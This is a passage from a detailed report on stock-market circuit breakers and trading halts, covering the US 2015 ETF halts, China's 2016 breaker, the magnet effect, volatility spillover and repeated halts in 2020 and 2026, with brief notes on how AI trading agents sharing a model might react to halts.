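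By this measure, the pauses made trading more volatile and more expensive. For about half an hour after a pause, volatility was roughly twice what it would have been without one, and spreads were about 20 per cent wider for an hour. The share's price also moved less closely with the market and with the shares of other companies in its industry. That would make it harder to value a fund, since the obvious way to estimate a missing price is to look at similar shares.

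The benefit was faster price discovery, the process by which trading arrives at a price that lasts. Hautsch and Horvath used the orders entered during each pause to work out what the price would have been at each moment. After a sharp rise, the price matched its later stable level within about a minute with a pause, compared with about four minutes without one. After a sharp fall, the pause made no measurable difference, because prices had settled quickly even before the rule existed. The evidence that pauses help is therefore weakest for falls, which are what most people want a circuit breaker for. The calculation also leaves out 37 pauses after which no stable price emerged within an hour.

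There are also reasons to doubt the size of the harm. Until 2013 a share had to move 10 per cent to cause a pause, while the comparison moves needed only 5 per cent, so some paused shares had probably had a bigger initial shock. Spreads were already about 10 per cent wider 45 minutes before the pause. Hautsch and Horvath see this as a magnet effect, but few traders could have seen a pause coming that early. The paused shares may have been in more trouble than the comparison shares.

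Still, Hautsch and Horvath kept their main conclusion in the version published in 2019. Kasahara and Yamada (2026) reached a different conclusion in *Effectiveness of Trading Pauses*, finding that pauses on the Tokyo Stock Exchange reduced volatility and narrowed spreads. But the benefits were smaller for volatile shares that had been falling, especially when the whole market was falling too. Hautsch and Horvath could not directly test a day like 24 August because they left out any pause within two hours of the next one.

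### Changes to the bands and auctions

The first fix, in July 2016, was for shares that opened without a trade. The rule had set their first reference price at the midpoint between the highest bid and the lowest asking price, which could be badly wrong. For example, if a share closed at $40 on Friday and opened on Monday with one bid at $20 and one offer at $42, the midpoint would be $31. A 10 per cent band would end at $34.10, so buyers willing to pay a sensible $39 would cause a halt. The exchanges switched to the previous day's closing price in these cases. The number of halts then dropped significantly, according to the SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving the Eighteenth Amendment* (2019). A separate analysis by the SEC's economists confirmed the drop, which is the best evidence that any of the changes worked.

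A second set of changes, in November 2017, dealt with repeated halts. Previously, if the listing exchange had not reopened a share within ten minutes, other venues could start trading it. The Federal Register's *Joint Industry Plan; Notice of Filing of the Thirteenth Amendment* (2017) explains that all venues must now wait for the listing exchange's auction, which brings the waiting orders together. If the orders would produce a price outside the auction's permitted range, the exchange extends the halt and widens the range, and repeats this until the orders produce a price within the range. Traders can see the range and the number of extensions.

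The exchanges reported that reopening prices had been stable since the change, including during the volatile markets of February 2018. But they acknowledged that nothing like 24 August had happened since then, so the new auctions had not yet been tested on the problem they were meant to solve.

In April 2019 the SEC approved an end to the wider bands in the first 15 minutes of trading, because their sudden narrowing at 9:45 was causing halts. More than a fifth of all limit states and halts came in the five minutes after it. The same order made the whole rule permanent. The exchanges cited a study by SEC economists as evidence that the rule was useful. It found less extreme temporary volatility than under the pauses of 2010, although the result depended on the method.

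### One fall and hundreds of thresholds

The funds that halted on 24 August tended to be ones that moved with the US stock market. Gerig and Murphy ranked 926 funds by how closely their daily returns had followed the S&P 500 over the previous 40 trading days. Funds in the top quarter were 21 times more likely to halt than those in the bottom quarter. Among the more heavily traded funds, 51 per cent of those holding US shares halted, compared with 7 per cent of international funds and 4 per cent of bond and commodity funds.

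These figures allow a rough estimate of the effective number of funds. The 266 heavily traded US share funds had an average correlation of 0.84 with the index. If the index was the only thing any two of them had in common, their correlation with each other would be about 0.84 × 0.84, or 0.71. The effective number is then

266 / [1 + (265 × 0.71)] ≈ 1.4

The funds had been moving almost as one, yet each had its own threshold, its own five-minute clock and its own auction.

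Halting securities individually suits problems that are unrelated. If a mistaken order makes one company's share price collapse, traders can still use prices in the rest of the market to estimate what the share is worth, and the halt gives buyers time to notice. Most problems are of this kind. The LULD Plan Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) counts 10,763 halts in the year, or about 43 a day, and only 11 per cent of limit states led to halts. On 24 August 2015 there were about 30 times as many halts as on an average day in 2025, and each one removed a price that traders needed to value something else.

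The exchanges also had a 15-minute market-wide halt, but the official S&P 500 index showed a fall of only 5.2 per cent, short of the 7 per cent needed to trigger it. The index used only trades on each share's home exchange, so shares that had not yet opened in New York still counted at Friday's closing price. SPY's holdings had fallen by about 8 per cent when recalculated from live trades on all venues. A market-wide halt would at least have stopped and restarted everything together, but it is less clear whether this would have helped, since SPY had recovered its opening price by 9:40, when the halt would probably still have been in force.

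Operators of AI agents that share a model would face much the same choice between individual and group-wide breakers. Suppose each of a thousand agents had its own circuit breaker that stopped it once its losses passed a limit. A fault in the model would stop the agents at different times, depending on what each client owned, and those still running would keep trading with the same fault. An operator watching each breaker separately might spend the first few minutes investigating what looked like separate problems. A trigger based on the whole group could catch the fault sooner, if it did not use the last known figures from agents that had already stopped.

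## China's four-day circuit breaker in January 2016 and the magnet effect

China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker, with a first threshold of 5 per cent, four months after the US one failed to trigger on 24 August 2015. The Chinese breaker closed the market early on two of its first four trading days, and the regulator then suspended it. Many people blamed the early closes on the magnet effect, the rush to sell before a halt.

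### Two early closures

The CSI 300, an index of 300 large Chinese companies, fell 45 per cent between June and August 2015, according to Jian, Zhu and colleagues in *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers*. The regulator hoped a circuit breaker would calm the market. If the index rose or fell 5 per cent from the previous day's close, share trading would stop for 15 minutes. HKEX, which operates Hong Kong's stock exchange, told its members that traders could enter and cancel orders during the pause and that an auction would then restart trading. A move of 7 per cent would close the market for the rest of the day.

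| | Monday 4 January | Thursday 7 January |
|---|---|---|
| Index down 5 per cent, trading stops | 1:12 pm | 9:42 am |
| Trading resumes | 1:27 pm | 9:57 am |
| Index down 7 per cent, market closes | About 1:33 pm | About 9:58 am |
| Trading time between the two halts | About six minutes | One to two minutes |

On 4 January the index spent most of the morning about 4 per cent down and reached the first threshold soon after lunch. About 11 per cent of the day's trading in CSI 300 shares took place in the six minutes after the pause, according to UBS analysts quoted by cnyes (2016). That is nearly three times the average pace before the pause.

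On 7 January the market opened at 9:30 and traded for less than 15 minutes in total. Trades continued briefly after the index reached each threshold because the exchanges needed time to calculate the index and stop their systems. Tang (2016) reports that the index was down 5.38 per cent when the first halt took effect. It then had to fall only another 1.7 per cent to close the market for the day. In the United States, the index has to fall about 6.5 per cent further to get from the first threshold to the second, and the second halt, like the first, lasts only 15 minutes.

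Traders had also learned little during the 15-minute pause. One of their worries was that a ban on share sales by large shareholders was about to expire. In a statement on 5 January, printed in Science and Technology Daily's *证监会发声明 回应大股东减持、熔断机制* (2016), the regulator promised new limits on such sales. It published them on 7 January, after the market had closed for the day. If it had published them during the pause, traders would at least have had new information to consider.

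### Why the regulator suspended the rule

In the same statement on 5 January, the regulator defended the circuit breaker, saying that it gave investors time to think and restrained program trading, which tends to amplify price moves. Two days later, its spokesman Deng Ge announced the suspension. Deng said that the breaker was not the main reason for the slump but that its "negative effect" had "outweighed its positive effect", as quoted in Fortune's *China suspends market circuit breaker after stock rout* (2016). According to Kankanews (2016), the regulator also said that a magnet effect had sped up the fall.

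The threshold was also low for such a volatile market. BOFIT (2016), the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies, reported that the rule would have stopped trading 20 times during the previous summer. Frequent halts were therefore likely even if nobody had rushed to sell before trading stopped.

### How borrowing can pull prices towards a halt

A halt can push prices down even if nobody panics. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and Wang, 2017) showed this with a mathematical model of a single trading day. Chen, Petukhov and Wang later revised the paper with Hao Xing and published it as Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024). In the 2017 version, one stock stands for the whole market. Optimists own 90 per cent of the wealth. Pessimists own the rest and expect the stock's underlying value to grow 2 percentage points less over the day than the optimists do. The optimists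 use leverage, which means they borrow from the pessimists to buy more of the stock than they could otherwise afford.

Without a circuit breaker, the price is a weighted average of what the share would be worth to each group:

S = 1 / (w₁/S₁ + w₂/S₂)

S₁ is what the price would be if all investors were optimists, S₂ is what it would be if all were pessimists, and w₁ and w₂ are the optimists' and pessimists' shares of total wealth. If S₁ is $100 and S₂ is $98, the price is about $99.80, because the optimists hold most of the wealth.

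A halt makes the optimists' borrowing dangerous. Suppose an investor has $100 and borrows another $100 to hold $200 of shares. While the market is open, she can sell as the price falls and repay the loan. If a halt closes the market for the rest of the day, she can't sell, and a fall of more than half would leave her owing more than her shares are worth. The investors in the model will not accept any risk of ruin, so the optimists have to repay everything they have borrowed before trading stops.

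To do that they must sell shares, and only the pessimists can buy them. The pessimists will put all their own money into shares only if the price is low enough for them. The price when trading halts is therefore the lower of S₁ and S₂, which is $98 in the example, even though the pessimists own only a tenth of the wealth.

Traders anticipate this, so the price falls below its normal level before the halt. Anyone who buys just above the threshold may soon have to sell at the pessimists' price. This lowers the price by up to 1.2 per cent a quarter of the way through the day, but by at most 0.3 per cent three-quarters of the way through, because less of the day remains for the two groups to disagree about.

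Volatility rises for a related reason. Near the threshold, bad news lowers the share's underlying value and also pushes the price closer to the pessimists' valuation, so it moves the price more than usual. If the market reaches the threshold a quarter of the way through the day, volatility rises to 6 per cent a day, compared with about 3 per cent without a breaker.

Higher volatility in turn makes a halt more likely. For a price that moves randomly, with no trend and constant daily volatility σ, the chance of falling by a distance d within a fraction h of the day is

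Chance = 2Φ(−d / (σ√h))

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. Suppose the threshold is 1 per cent away and there are 30 minutes to go in which to reach it, out of a trading day of six and a half hours. The chance is about 23 per cent if volatility is 3 per cent, and 42 per cent if it is 4.5 per cent. With the threshold only 0.1 per cent away, the figures are 90 and 94 per cent. In the full model, volatility rises as the price falls, but the pattern is similar. The breaker hardly matters when the threshold is far away. Its effect grows as the price gets closer, then shrinks again once a halt is almost certain anyway.

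The rise in volatility is greatest when the pessimists own very little, because the price then starts close to the optimists' valuation and has further to fall. But this result depends on assuming that the share's value can drop by any amount while the market is closed. When Chen and his co-authors limited the possible drop, the breaker still lowered prices and raised volatility if optimists owned 30 or 60 per cent of the wealth. At 90 per cent, it raised prices and lowered volatility, because the optimists could hold all the shares with a small, safe amount of borrowing, and the pessimists, who had bet on a fall, had to cut their positions. The main calculations use 90 per cent, so I would not put much weight on the exact sizes of the effects they give.

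The model also leaves out the problems that halts are meant to solve, such as buyers who cannot see how much is for sale, so it measures the harm from a halt without weighing it against the benefits. It fits China's 7 per cent closure better than the 15-minute pause, because an investor with debts has much less to fear from such a short halt.

### Tests in China, Taiwan and Europe

Jian and colleagues looked for a magnet effect in CSI 300 futures, using 624 one-minute intervals from the four days when the rule was in force. For each minute, they measured how far the index was from the lower threshold and what futures prices did next. Prices did not become more likely to fall as the index neared the threshold. Even when the index was in the lowest tenth of the range between the two thresholds, prices fell only about half the time. Ordinary volatility did not rise significantly either.

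Sudden price jumps did become more likely. For each tenth of the range that the index moved towards the lower threshold, the chance of a jump in the next minute rose by about 1.2 percentage points. That is a large increase, since jumps occurred in only 1.6 per cent of all minutes, but the estimate is based on just ten jumps. Trading volume also rose, while the number of orders waiting at the best prices stayed about the same, which looks more like a rush to trade than a withdrawal of buyers.

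*The impacts of circuit breakers on China's stock market* (Li, Hou and Zhang, 2021) used detailed trading data from Shanghai and found a downward magnet effect in both individual shares and the index.

Daily price limits provide many more cases to study, because single shares reach them far more often than a whole market halts. In *The magnet effect of price limits*, Cho, Russell and colleagues (2003) studied price movements within the day on the Taiwan Stock Exchange. Prices clearly accelerated towards the upper limit, even after allowing for momentum, the tendency of a moving price to keep moving. The evidence for the lower limit was weak. Hsieh, Kim and Yang (2009) later found the magnet effect at both limits in Taiwan.

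Fear of being unable to sell cannot cause a strong pull towards the upper limit, so it is harder to use these results to explain crashes. Speculators may create some of the pull deliberately. VoxChina's *Daily Price Limits and the Magnet Effect* describes speculators in Shenzhen who push a share up to its limit and sell it the next day.

Clapham (2018), in *Is There a Magnet Effect of Rule-Based Circuit Breakers*, examined 3,271 short trading interruptions on two large European exchanges and found no magnet effect. Trading slowed and volatility fell as prices approached the threshold, and falling prices began to recover. The results were similar regardless of whether the exchange had disclosed the threshold or how active high-frequency traders were.

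These findings are easier to reconcile if the effect depends on how much a halt harms traders. A short interruption in Europe gives them little reason to rush to trade first, while losing a whole day's trading in China could be serious. The width of the limits may matter too. *An Anatomy of the Magnet Effect* found that trading on the Korea Stock Exchange accelerated more towards narrow limits than towards wide ones.

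### Why the effect is hard to identify

A market that is down 4.9 per cent has usually fallen for a reason, which may push it down further even without a threshold at 5 per cent. There were several such reasons on 7 January. Li (2016), in *A股再度熔断 “心结”待解价值渐显*, lists a sharp fall in the Chinese currency, oil at its lowest price since 2009 and losses on foreign stock markets the night before. Jian and colleagues write that there were no major economic shocks while the rule was in force, which is hard to reconcile with that list.

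The speed of the fall on 7 January is weaker evidence of a rush to sell than it seems. The index opened 1.66 per cent down and was 5 per cent down twelve minutes later. At that pace it would have been 7 per cent down by about 9:49 without a halt, some nine minutes earlier than it was. The plunge after the fifteen-minute pause may have been mostly selling that had built up during it. The first day is better evidence of a rush, because the index had been fairly steady for most of the morning.

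To isolate the magnet effect, researchers need to compare similar falls with and without a threshold. Jian and colleagues used five trading days in June 2015, when China had no circuit breaker and the index twice fell more than 5 per cent. They found no significant link between jumps and the distance to an imaginary threshold. But the estimate was in the same direction as the one for January and a little under half as large. There were too few jumps to show convincingly that the two periods differed.

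A larger dataset does not solve this problem either. *Magnet effects of circuit breakers in electronic order‐driven markets* (Xiang and Lu, 2023) uses more than 30 million observations of individual shares, but all of them relate to the same four halts on two days. Shares that fall together provide much less independent evidence than their number suggests, just as a thousand similar agents have a small effective number.

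The 2024 version of the Chen model includes a test on S&P 500 futures from 2013 to 2020. Vereckey's *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers* reports that volatility and trading volume rose as the market neared a threshold, and that volatility rose more steeply close to it. The model predicts this, but volatility and volume also tend to rise in any bad fall. Clapham's comparison of disclosed and undisclosed thresholds, which found no magnet effect, separates the two explanations more directly, because traders cannot rush towards a threshold they do not know about.

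### Would agents that share a model rush together?

Agents that know the halt rule and reason alike could make a magnet effect stronger. The argument has four premises:

1. The agents know where the threshold is and how close the price is to it.
2. A halt would cost them enough that they prefer to sell before it.
3. Because they share a model, they decide to sell at nearly the same point.
4. Too few other traders want to buy at that moment, so the selling pushes the price into the threshold.

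The agents would know the threshold and how close the market was to it, because exchanges publish their rules and prices are available immediately. Whether they have reason to avoid a halt depends more on their clients than on the underlying AI model. An agent investing borrowed money could face ruin if it cannot sell, much like the optimists in the Chen model. An agent managing debt-free retirement savings could wait out a 15-minute pause with little harm, although a badly written instruction to avoid losses might still make it sell.

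Sharing a model matters most for when agents sell. Suppose a thousand agents all want to sell before the market falls 5 per cent. If they choose exit points spread evenly between falls of 3 and 5 per cent, about 50 agents will sell for every tenth of a percentage point the market drops. If they all choose 4.5 per cent, nearly all thousand may sell within the same tenth of a point. Buyers who could have absorbed 50 orders at a time would then face about twenty times as many.

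An agent that expects this would try to sell slightly earlier, at 4.4 per cent. If the others reason the same way, they will all move to 4.4 per cent too, and then to 4.3. The rush could therefore begin well before the threshold. But agents that know they are alike might instead realise that they would all do better by waiting. It is hard to predict which a particular model would do, and its behaviour could depend on how its operators worded their instructions.

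If everyone in the Chen model has the same beliefs, nobody borrows from anyone else and the circuit breaker has no effect on prices. Similar agents are therefore not dangerous by themselves. The danger arises when a large group of similar agents has borrowed money and can sell only to a small group that values the shares less. Even then, the version of the model with limited price drops suggests that the effect could reverse if the large group is rich enough to keep its shares.

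The market studies do not test this argument, because the traders in them were people and conventional programs. Clapham's results are mildly reassuring, since high-frequency programs could have rushed to leave the market and apparently did not, but those programs did not share a model and the halts were short. *Comparing effects of price limit and circuit breaker in stock exchanges* (2023) used simulated traders, some of whom followed rules for selling to limit losses. Circuit breakers and price limits prevented falls about equally well when they had the same settings, but selling after a loss is different from selling because a halt is coming. A direct test would place AI agents in the same simulated market with and without a known threshold, and compare groups that share a model with groups that do not.

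Changing the trigger might weaken the effect. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* proposes halting trading when volatility, rather than the price, passes a set level, and finds in a mathematical model that this reduces the harm. Hui Chen, who co-developed the 2017 model, told Vereckey that regulators should look for direct signs of disorderly trading instead of relying on prices alone. Agents might still learn to predict such a trigger, particularly if its formula is public. Chen also recommends setting the threshold further from normal price movements in volatile markets like China's, which would at least give agents fewer occasions to try.

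## Price limits in Tokyo, the 2016 fall of sterling and volatility spillover

Economists use the term volatility spillover for turbulence that a trading halt delays or moves to another market. A share that could not fall far enough on Monday may fall again on Tuesday, or a halt in one market can make trading harder in another that is still open. Daily price limits in Tokyo provide the classic evidence of spillover over time. The night in October 2016 when sterling lost about 9 per cent of its value in under a minute is a useful case of spillover across markets.

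### Spillover over time: Tokyo's price limits

On the Tokyo Stock Exchange, a share's price may move only a set number of yen from the previous day's close. Kim and Rhee (1997), in *Price Limit Performance*, used these limits to test complaints that price limits push volatility into the following days, delay prices in reaching their proper level, and prevent trades people want to make.

Kim and Rhee compared shares that hit the limit with shares that nearly did. Suppose a share closed at 1,000 yen and can move by at most 200 yen the next day. If it falls to 800, it has hit the limit. If it falls only to 815, it belongs in the comparison group because it has moved more than 90 per cent of the way to the limit. The two falls are almost the same size, so the two groups should behave similarly afterwards if the limit has no effect.

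Data from 1989 to 1992 seemed to support all three complaints about price limits. Volatility jumped in both groups on the day of the limit hit, but it took longer to return to normal in the shares that had hit the limit. Those shares were also more likely to keep moving in the same direction. Trading in them rose the next day, while it dropped in the comparison group.

Some of this is arithmetic. If bad news makes the share worth 700 yen, the limit holds it at 800 on the first day, and it falls another 12.5 per cent on the second. Without a limit, the full 30 per cent fall could have come on the first day. The limit postpones part of the fall without adding to it, although anyone who bought at 800 loses money.

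The two groups probably received different news, which weakens the comparison. A share may stop at 815 because the news justified a fall only that far. The news about the share that hit 800 may have been much worse, which could keep traders arguing about its value for days with or without a limit.

Brugler, Linton and colleagues (2018) point out a related problem in *The cross-sectional spillovers of single stock circuit breakers*, a Bank of England staff study. Researchers pick the near misses knowing that the price went no further, so they select shares that had already calmed down. To show how much this matters, Brugler and colleagues invented a limit of 7 per cent for shares in London, where the real limits were 10 per cent or more. They compared shares that crossed 7 per cent with shares that passed 6 per cent but stayed below 7 per cent for the next 15 minutes.

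Shares that crossed 7 per cent were more volatile, traded more and were about 29 percentage points more likely to keep moving in the same direction, even though no rule stopped trading at that level. Kim and Rhee had found the same three signs in Tokyo.

Kim and Rhee could still be right. The London test covered the next few minutes, when a near miss is calm by definition, whereas the Tokyo comparison covered the following days, when the near-miss shares were free to move again. But volatility tends to persist from one day to the next, so some of the bias probably carried over.

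Two later studies don't use near misses for comparison, and their findings differ. Brugler and Linton (2014), in *Single stock circuit breakers on the London Stock Exchange*, compared reopening auctions of different lengths and found that longer ones made later trading in the halted share worse. Kim, Liu and Yang (2013), in *Reconsidering Price Limit Effectiveness*, compared periods with and without price limits in China and found that limits reduced temporary volatility. Kim also co-wrote the Tokyo study. Much else may have changed in China between the two periods, so this comparison is also imperfect. Limits do seem to delay part of a large price move, but the evidence that they make shares more volatile overall is weaker.

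### Spillover across markets: sterling on 7 October 2016

Sterling began to fall at about seven minutes past midnight British time, when London was closed and Asian trading had barely started. According to *The 2016 Sterling Flash Episode* (Noss, Crowley-Reidy and Pedace, 2018), it fell by nearly 10 per cent against the dollar in about 40 seconds on one trading platform. It recovered most of the loss within ten minutes.

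*The sterling 'flash event' of 7 October 2016* (2017), a report by the Markets Committee of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an organisation of central banks, attributes sterling's fall to a combination of factors. These included the time of day and selling by banks to hedge options, contracts that give the holder the right to buy or sell at a fixed price. As sterling fell, these banks had to sell more of it to limit their risk, much as portfolio insurers had sold shares in 1987.

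During the fall, an automatic rule paused trading in sterling futures in Chicago. The pause did not apply to the spot market, where people exchange currencies immediately, so that market stayed open. The spot market has no central exchange. Banks and other dealers quote prices to customers and on several electronic platforms, and many of their programs use the futures price as a guide. Those programs lost that guide when the futures stopped trading.

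In a passage that Trading Game reproduces, the committee wrote that the futures halt and the shortage of orders on the main spot platform "encouraged further withdrawal of liquidity by providers reliant on data from those venues". It was fairly definite about this withdrawal but more cautious about what set off the halt, writing only that other factors "appear to have contributed". It also named two failing data sources and did not say how much of the withdrawal the futures halt alone caused.

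Noss and colleagues tested whether selling alone could explain the fall. They used past trading to estimate how far the observed sell orders should have pushed the price down, and got a range of 1.03 to 2.87 per cent. In the first 15 seconds sterling fell 1.8 per cent, well within that range. Two seconds later there were almost no buy orders left on the platform, and the price fell much further than they had estimated.

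Something other than the volume of selling must therefore account for roughly 7 percentage points of the fall. The disappearance of buyers is the obvious candidate, but the calculation does not show why they left. Noss, Pedace and colleagues wrote in an earlier, more technical paper, *The October 2016 sterling flash episode* (2017), that the result "might support" the idea that the futures pause amplified the fall. In 2018 they added that it was difficult to know how much weight to give each explanation. Their data came from a platform that handled only 5 to 10 per cent of sterling-dollar trading. Their findings are also not independent of the BIS report, which BIS says drew on the Bank of England's analysis.

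Dealers may also have left because they could no longer pass on their risk. A dealer who buys sterling from a customer normally sells it on to another dealer. *Flash Crash in an OTC Market* (Schroeder, Allan and colleagues, 2018) examined private contracts to exchange sterling and dollars at a later date. Trades between dealers usually made up 61 per cent of this market, but only 2 per cent during the crash. Dealers could offset just 31 per cent of their trades with customers, and the cost of buying and then selling again rose to about 60 times its normal level.

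Schroeder and colleagues also found that trouble in these contracts and trouble in the spot market made each other worse, because dealers in each market took their prices partly from the other. The BIS report describes the same kind of dependence, but the data do not cover the Chicago futures. Dealers may have stopped trading with one another partly because the futures price was missing, or they might have stopped anyway.

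### What happens when futures stop for another reason

Technical failures offer a cleaner test than price-triggered halts because they can stop trading when prices are calm. On 28 November 2025, a cooling failure at a data centre near Chicago stopped CME's futures for about 11 hours, along with EBS, a spot platform CME owns. *How resilient are decentralised markets?* (Barthe, Frei and Maag, 2026), written for the Swiss National Bank, studies the outage's effect on currencies.

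This outage is useful to study because it hit some currencies harder than others. Sterling trades mainly on a rival platform, run by LSEG, that stayed open. The figures below come from *Currency trading costs jumped during November's CME outage, SNB report says*, John's Reuters summary of the study.

| Currencies | Main spot platform | Chicago futures | Spread during the outage |
|---|---|---|---|
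| Euro/dollar | Down | Down | 3 to 8 times its usual size |
| Pairs such as sterling/dollar | Open | Down | 2 to 5 times its usual size |
| Pairs on LSEG without Chicago futures | Open | None | Unchanged |

The middle row comes closest to testing the sterling story. The main sterling market was working and there was no crash, yet the cost of trading sterling at least doubled. Currencies on the same platform that had no Chicago futures showed no change, so a general loss of confidence is an unlikely explanation. Futures account for only roughly 2 per cent of currency trading, according to Risk.net's *CME outage sparks FX soul search*. Other traders mainly needed the futures market for its prices.

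Lambert (2026), in *The Last Look…*, a column on currency markets, thinks that headlines about dependence on futures went too far. In Lambert's view, the trouble was confined to a few non-bank trading firms and to trades of about a million dollars or less. Banks carried on as normal because they match many of their customers' orders against one another, which gave them another way to judge the price. This is a fair correction about the scale of the damage, and Barthe and colleagues agree that trading remained possible throughout. Lambert's account also suggests that having a source of information outside Chicago protected the banks.

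Government bonds showed the same dependence more severely. In *Outages in sovereign bond markets*, Kerssenfischer and Helmus studied two days in 2020 when faulty software stopped Eurex, the exchange for euro-area bond futures, for several hours. The bonds could still trade, but firm offers to buy or sell German bonds almost entirely disappeared from the main platform where dealers trade with one another. Estimates of current bond prices from three competing data companies all went stale as soon as the futures stopped.

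The dependence ran in one direction, since the futures market barely reacted when the dealers' bond platform opened two and a half hours late in January 2010. A halt therefore seems to spread from a market to the markets that copy it, and a regulator who knew only that two markets usually move together could not tell which one copies the other.

Dealers withdrew mainly because they couldn't sell futures during the outage, which is how they normally protect themselves when they buy bonds from a customer. Uncertainty about what bonds were worth was less of a problem, since the few trades dealers still made were at sensible prices. Giving them an estimated futures price would therefore have solved only part of the problem. Customers who still needed to trade had to deal directly with one another, often at prices far from fair value.

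### Single-share halts in London

Not every halt spreads trouble to other shares. In the main part of their study, Brugler and colleagues examined what happens to other shares when the London Stock Exchange halts one. They compared 169 halts in July and August 2011 with 135 occasions when a share came within a percentage point of its limit but did not reach it. They matched each halt to the five near misses closest in date and time of day, then measured average trading conditions in all the other shares over the next 15 minutes. Leaving out the share that had moved largely avoided the problem with near misses that they had identified in earlier work.

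Other shares became less volatile after a halt. Brugler and colleagues put the fall at about half a standard deviation, but they seem to have divided an effect measured in logarithms by a standard deviation measured in ordinary units. With both in logarithms, the effect is about a seventh of a standard deviation, or a fall of 7 per cent in their measure of volatility. Spreads narrowed by just under 1 per cent. Both results are only just statistically significant by the usual test, and fall slightly short of significance under a second method. The halts may have helped other shares a little, and there is no sign that they harmed them.

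In *Intraday rallies and crashes*, Cui and Gozluklu (2016) found the opposite in the United States, where halts in single shares came with large price moves and heavy trading in related shares. They point to strategies such as pairs trading, in which a trader buys one share and sells a similar one. If one of the two stops trading, the trader can adjust only the other. Brugler and colleagues suggest that the US rule responded to a different kind of event, a very fast move in one company's share.

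They also warn that the two months they studied did not include stress as severe as on 24 August 2015, when halted shares left traders unable to value funds. Whether traders need the halted price to value other assets probably matters more than the difference between countries. Few traders need the share price of one medium-sized London company for this, so halting its shares removes a source of alarm and does little harm, but far more need the price of a leading futures contract.

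### How a halt can synchronise programs

Suppose 100 dealers' programs quote prices in a market that has no circuit breaker. They usually stop for unrelated reasons, so about five stop in a typical minute and others soon return. But 60 of them also contain a sensible rule to stop quoting if the futures price goes missing. While the futures trade, this rule has no effect, and measurements of the programs' behavior would show little correlation. When the exchange halts the futures to calm that market, all 60 programs stop at once, causing a correlated failure in the market where they quote.

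To find such a risk in advance, a regulator would have to ask which inputs each program needs and what it does without them. An exchange can also reduce the damage by continuing to publish information during a halt. The London Stock Exchange, for example, shows the price at which waiting orders would trade if the auction took place at that moment, and other programs can use that price as an input.

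AI agents that share a model could react alike to a missing input even if nobody had written a rule for it. If an operator shut down a service that supplied prices to a thousand agents, most of them might sell as a precaution, or most might keep using the last price they received. Operators could find out which by switching the service off in a simulation before adding a circuit breaker to the real one.

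## Repeated market-wide halts: the United States in 2020 and South Korea in 2026

US exchanges stopped all share trading four times in ten days in March 2020, as the coronavirus pandemic spread. South Korea's main share market stopped 11 times between January and 6 November 2026, after stopping only six times in all the years before. Repeated halts make it easier to see whether the cause of the selling is still there when trading resumes, and in both countries it often was. In South Korea, some of the selling came from funds that have to sell after any fall, whether or not trading stops.

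### Four halts in ten days

The US rule has three levels, all based on how far the S&P 500 has fallen from the previous day's close. Before 3:25 pm, a fall of 7 per cent stops trading in all shares for 15 minutes, and so does a fall of 13 per cent. Each of these levels can stop trading only once a day. A fall of 20 per cent at any time closes the market for the rest of the day.

| Date in 2020 | Start of the halt | S&P 500 at the close |
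|---|---|---|
| Monday 9 March | 9:34 am | 7.6 per cent down |
| Thursday 12 March | 9:35 am | 9.5 per cent down |
| Monday 16 March | 9:30 am | 12.0 per cent down |
| Wednesday 18 March | 12:56 pm | 5.2 per cent down |

On 16 March the halt came one second after the market opened. The Federal Reserve had cut interest rates almost to zero the evening before, and futures had fallen to their own limit overnight, so most of the selling pressure had built up while the share market was closed.

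On three of the four days, the index finished below the level at which trading had stopped. Between 6 and 18 March it lost about 19 per cent despite the halts. It reached its low on 23 March and began to recover the next day, after the Federal Reserve promised to buy government bonds without a fixed limit and to support lending to companies. No comparably important news came out during any of the 15-minute halts.

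The exchanges set up a working group with other market firms to review the halts. Its 2021 report concluded that the rule had worked as intended and that the halts seemed to have calmed the market without causing harm. It recommended keeping the thresholds and halt lengths, and the SEC made the rule permanent in 2022. But the exchanges were partly judging their own rule, and volatility tends to ease after an extreme moment even without a halt.

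Hui Chen and co-authors' study of S&P 500 futures up to 2020 is less favourable, because they found signs of a magnet effect. Both findings can be true, since the study covers the minutes before a halt and the working group mostly judged what followed. An approaching halt could speed up the last part of a fall, and the halt itself could still calm the market afterwards. The four halts are also weaker evidence than they look, because they all happened in the same crisis.

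### Eleven halts in South Korea

KOSPI is the name of both South Korea's main share market and its index. The Korea Exchange stops trading for 20 minutes if the index stays at least 8 per cent below the previous close for a full minute, according to NewsTomato's *코스피 8% 급락에 서킷브레이커 발동…올해 들어 8번째* (2026). The exchange has further thresholds at 15 and 20 per cent, and the 20 per cent threshold ends trading for the day.

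During the 20 minutes, traders can cancel orders but cannot enter new ones, according to NewsTomato. The exchange then accepts orders for ten minutes and restarts trading with an auction. Buyers in South Korea can therefore learn how much is for sale only in the last ten minutes, whereas in the halt that Greenwald and Stein had in mind, they learn this gradually.

Press reports differ on the number of KOSPI halts in 2026. The Korea Times' *Trading of KOSPI stocks suspended amid tech sell-off* (2026) called the halt on 6 November the tenth of the year, while Yoon (2026), in *미국발 'AI 쇼크' 韓 증시 초토화⋯'검은 금요일' 코스피 5000선 붕괴*, counted eleven. Adding up the KOSPI halts by date also gives eleven. The discrepancy probably comes from an error in July, when The Korea Times called the halts on both 13 July and 28 July the seventh of the year. Its later counts stayed one behind.

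Two of these came before June. The third was on 8 June, soon after the market opened, and followed the biggest one-day fall in US chip shares since March 2020. The table shows the other eight.

| Halt in 2026 | Index when trading stopped | After trading resumed |
|---|---|---|
| 4th: 23 June, 2:33 pm | 8.1 per cent down | Closed about 10 per cent down |
| 5th: 26 June, about 12:10 pm | More than 8 per cent down | Closed 5 to 6 per cent down |
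| 6th: 7 July, 1:51 pm | More than 8 per cent down | Closed at 7,656.31, 4.9 per cent down |
| 7th: 13 July, 1:28 pm | 6,871.20, 8.1 per cent down | 6,850.95 at 2:23 pm; closed almost 9 per cent down |
| 8th: 28 July, 10:13 am | 6,213.51, 8.0 per cent down | Closed about 10 or 11 per cent down (estimate) |
| 9th: 29 July, 12:31 pm | In the 5,500s, about 8 per cent down | More than 10 per cent down at one point |
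| 10th: 15 October, 12:38 pm | 5,528.05, 8.0 per cent down | Closed at about 5,554, 7.6 per cent down |
| 11th: 6 November, 9:03 am | 4,923.47, 8.6 per cent down | About 4,964 at 9:48 am; closed at 5,059.69, 6.0 per cent down |

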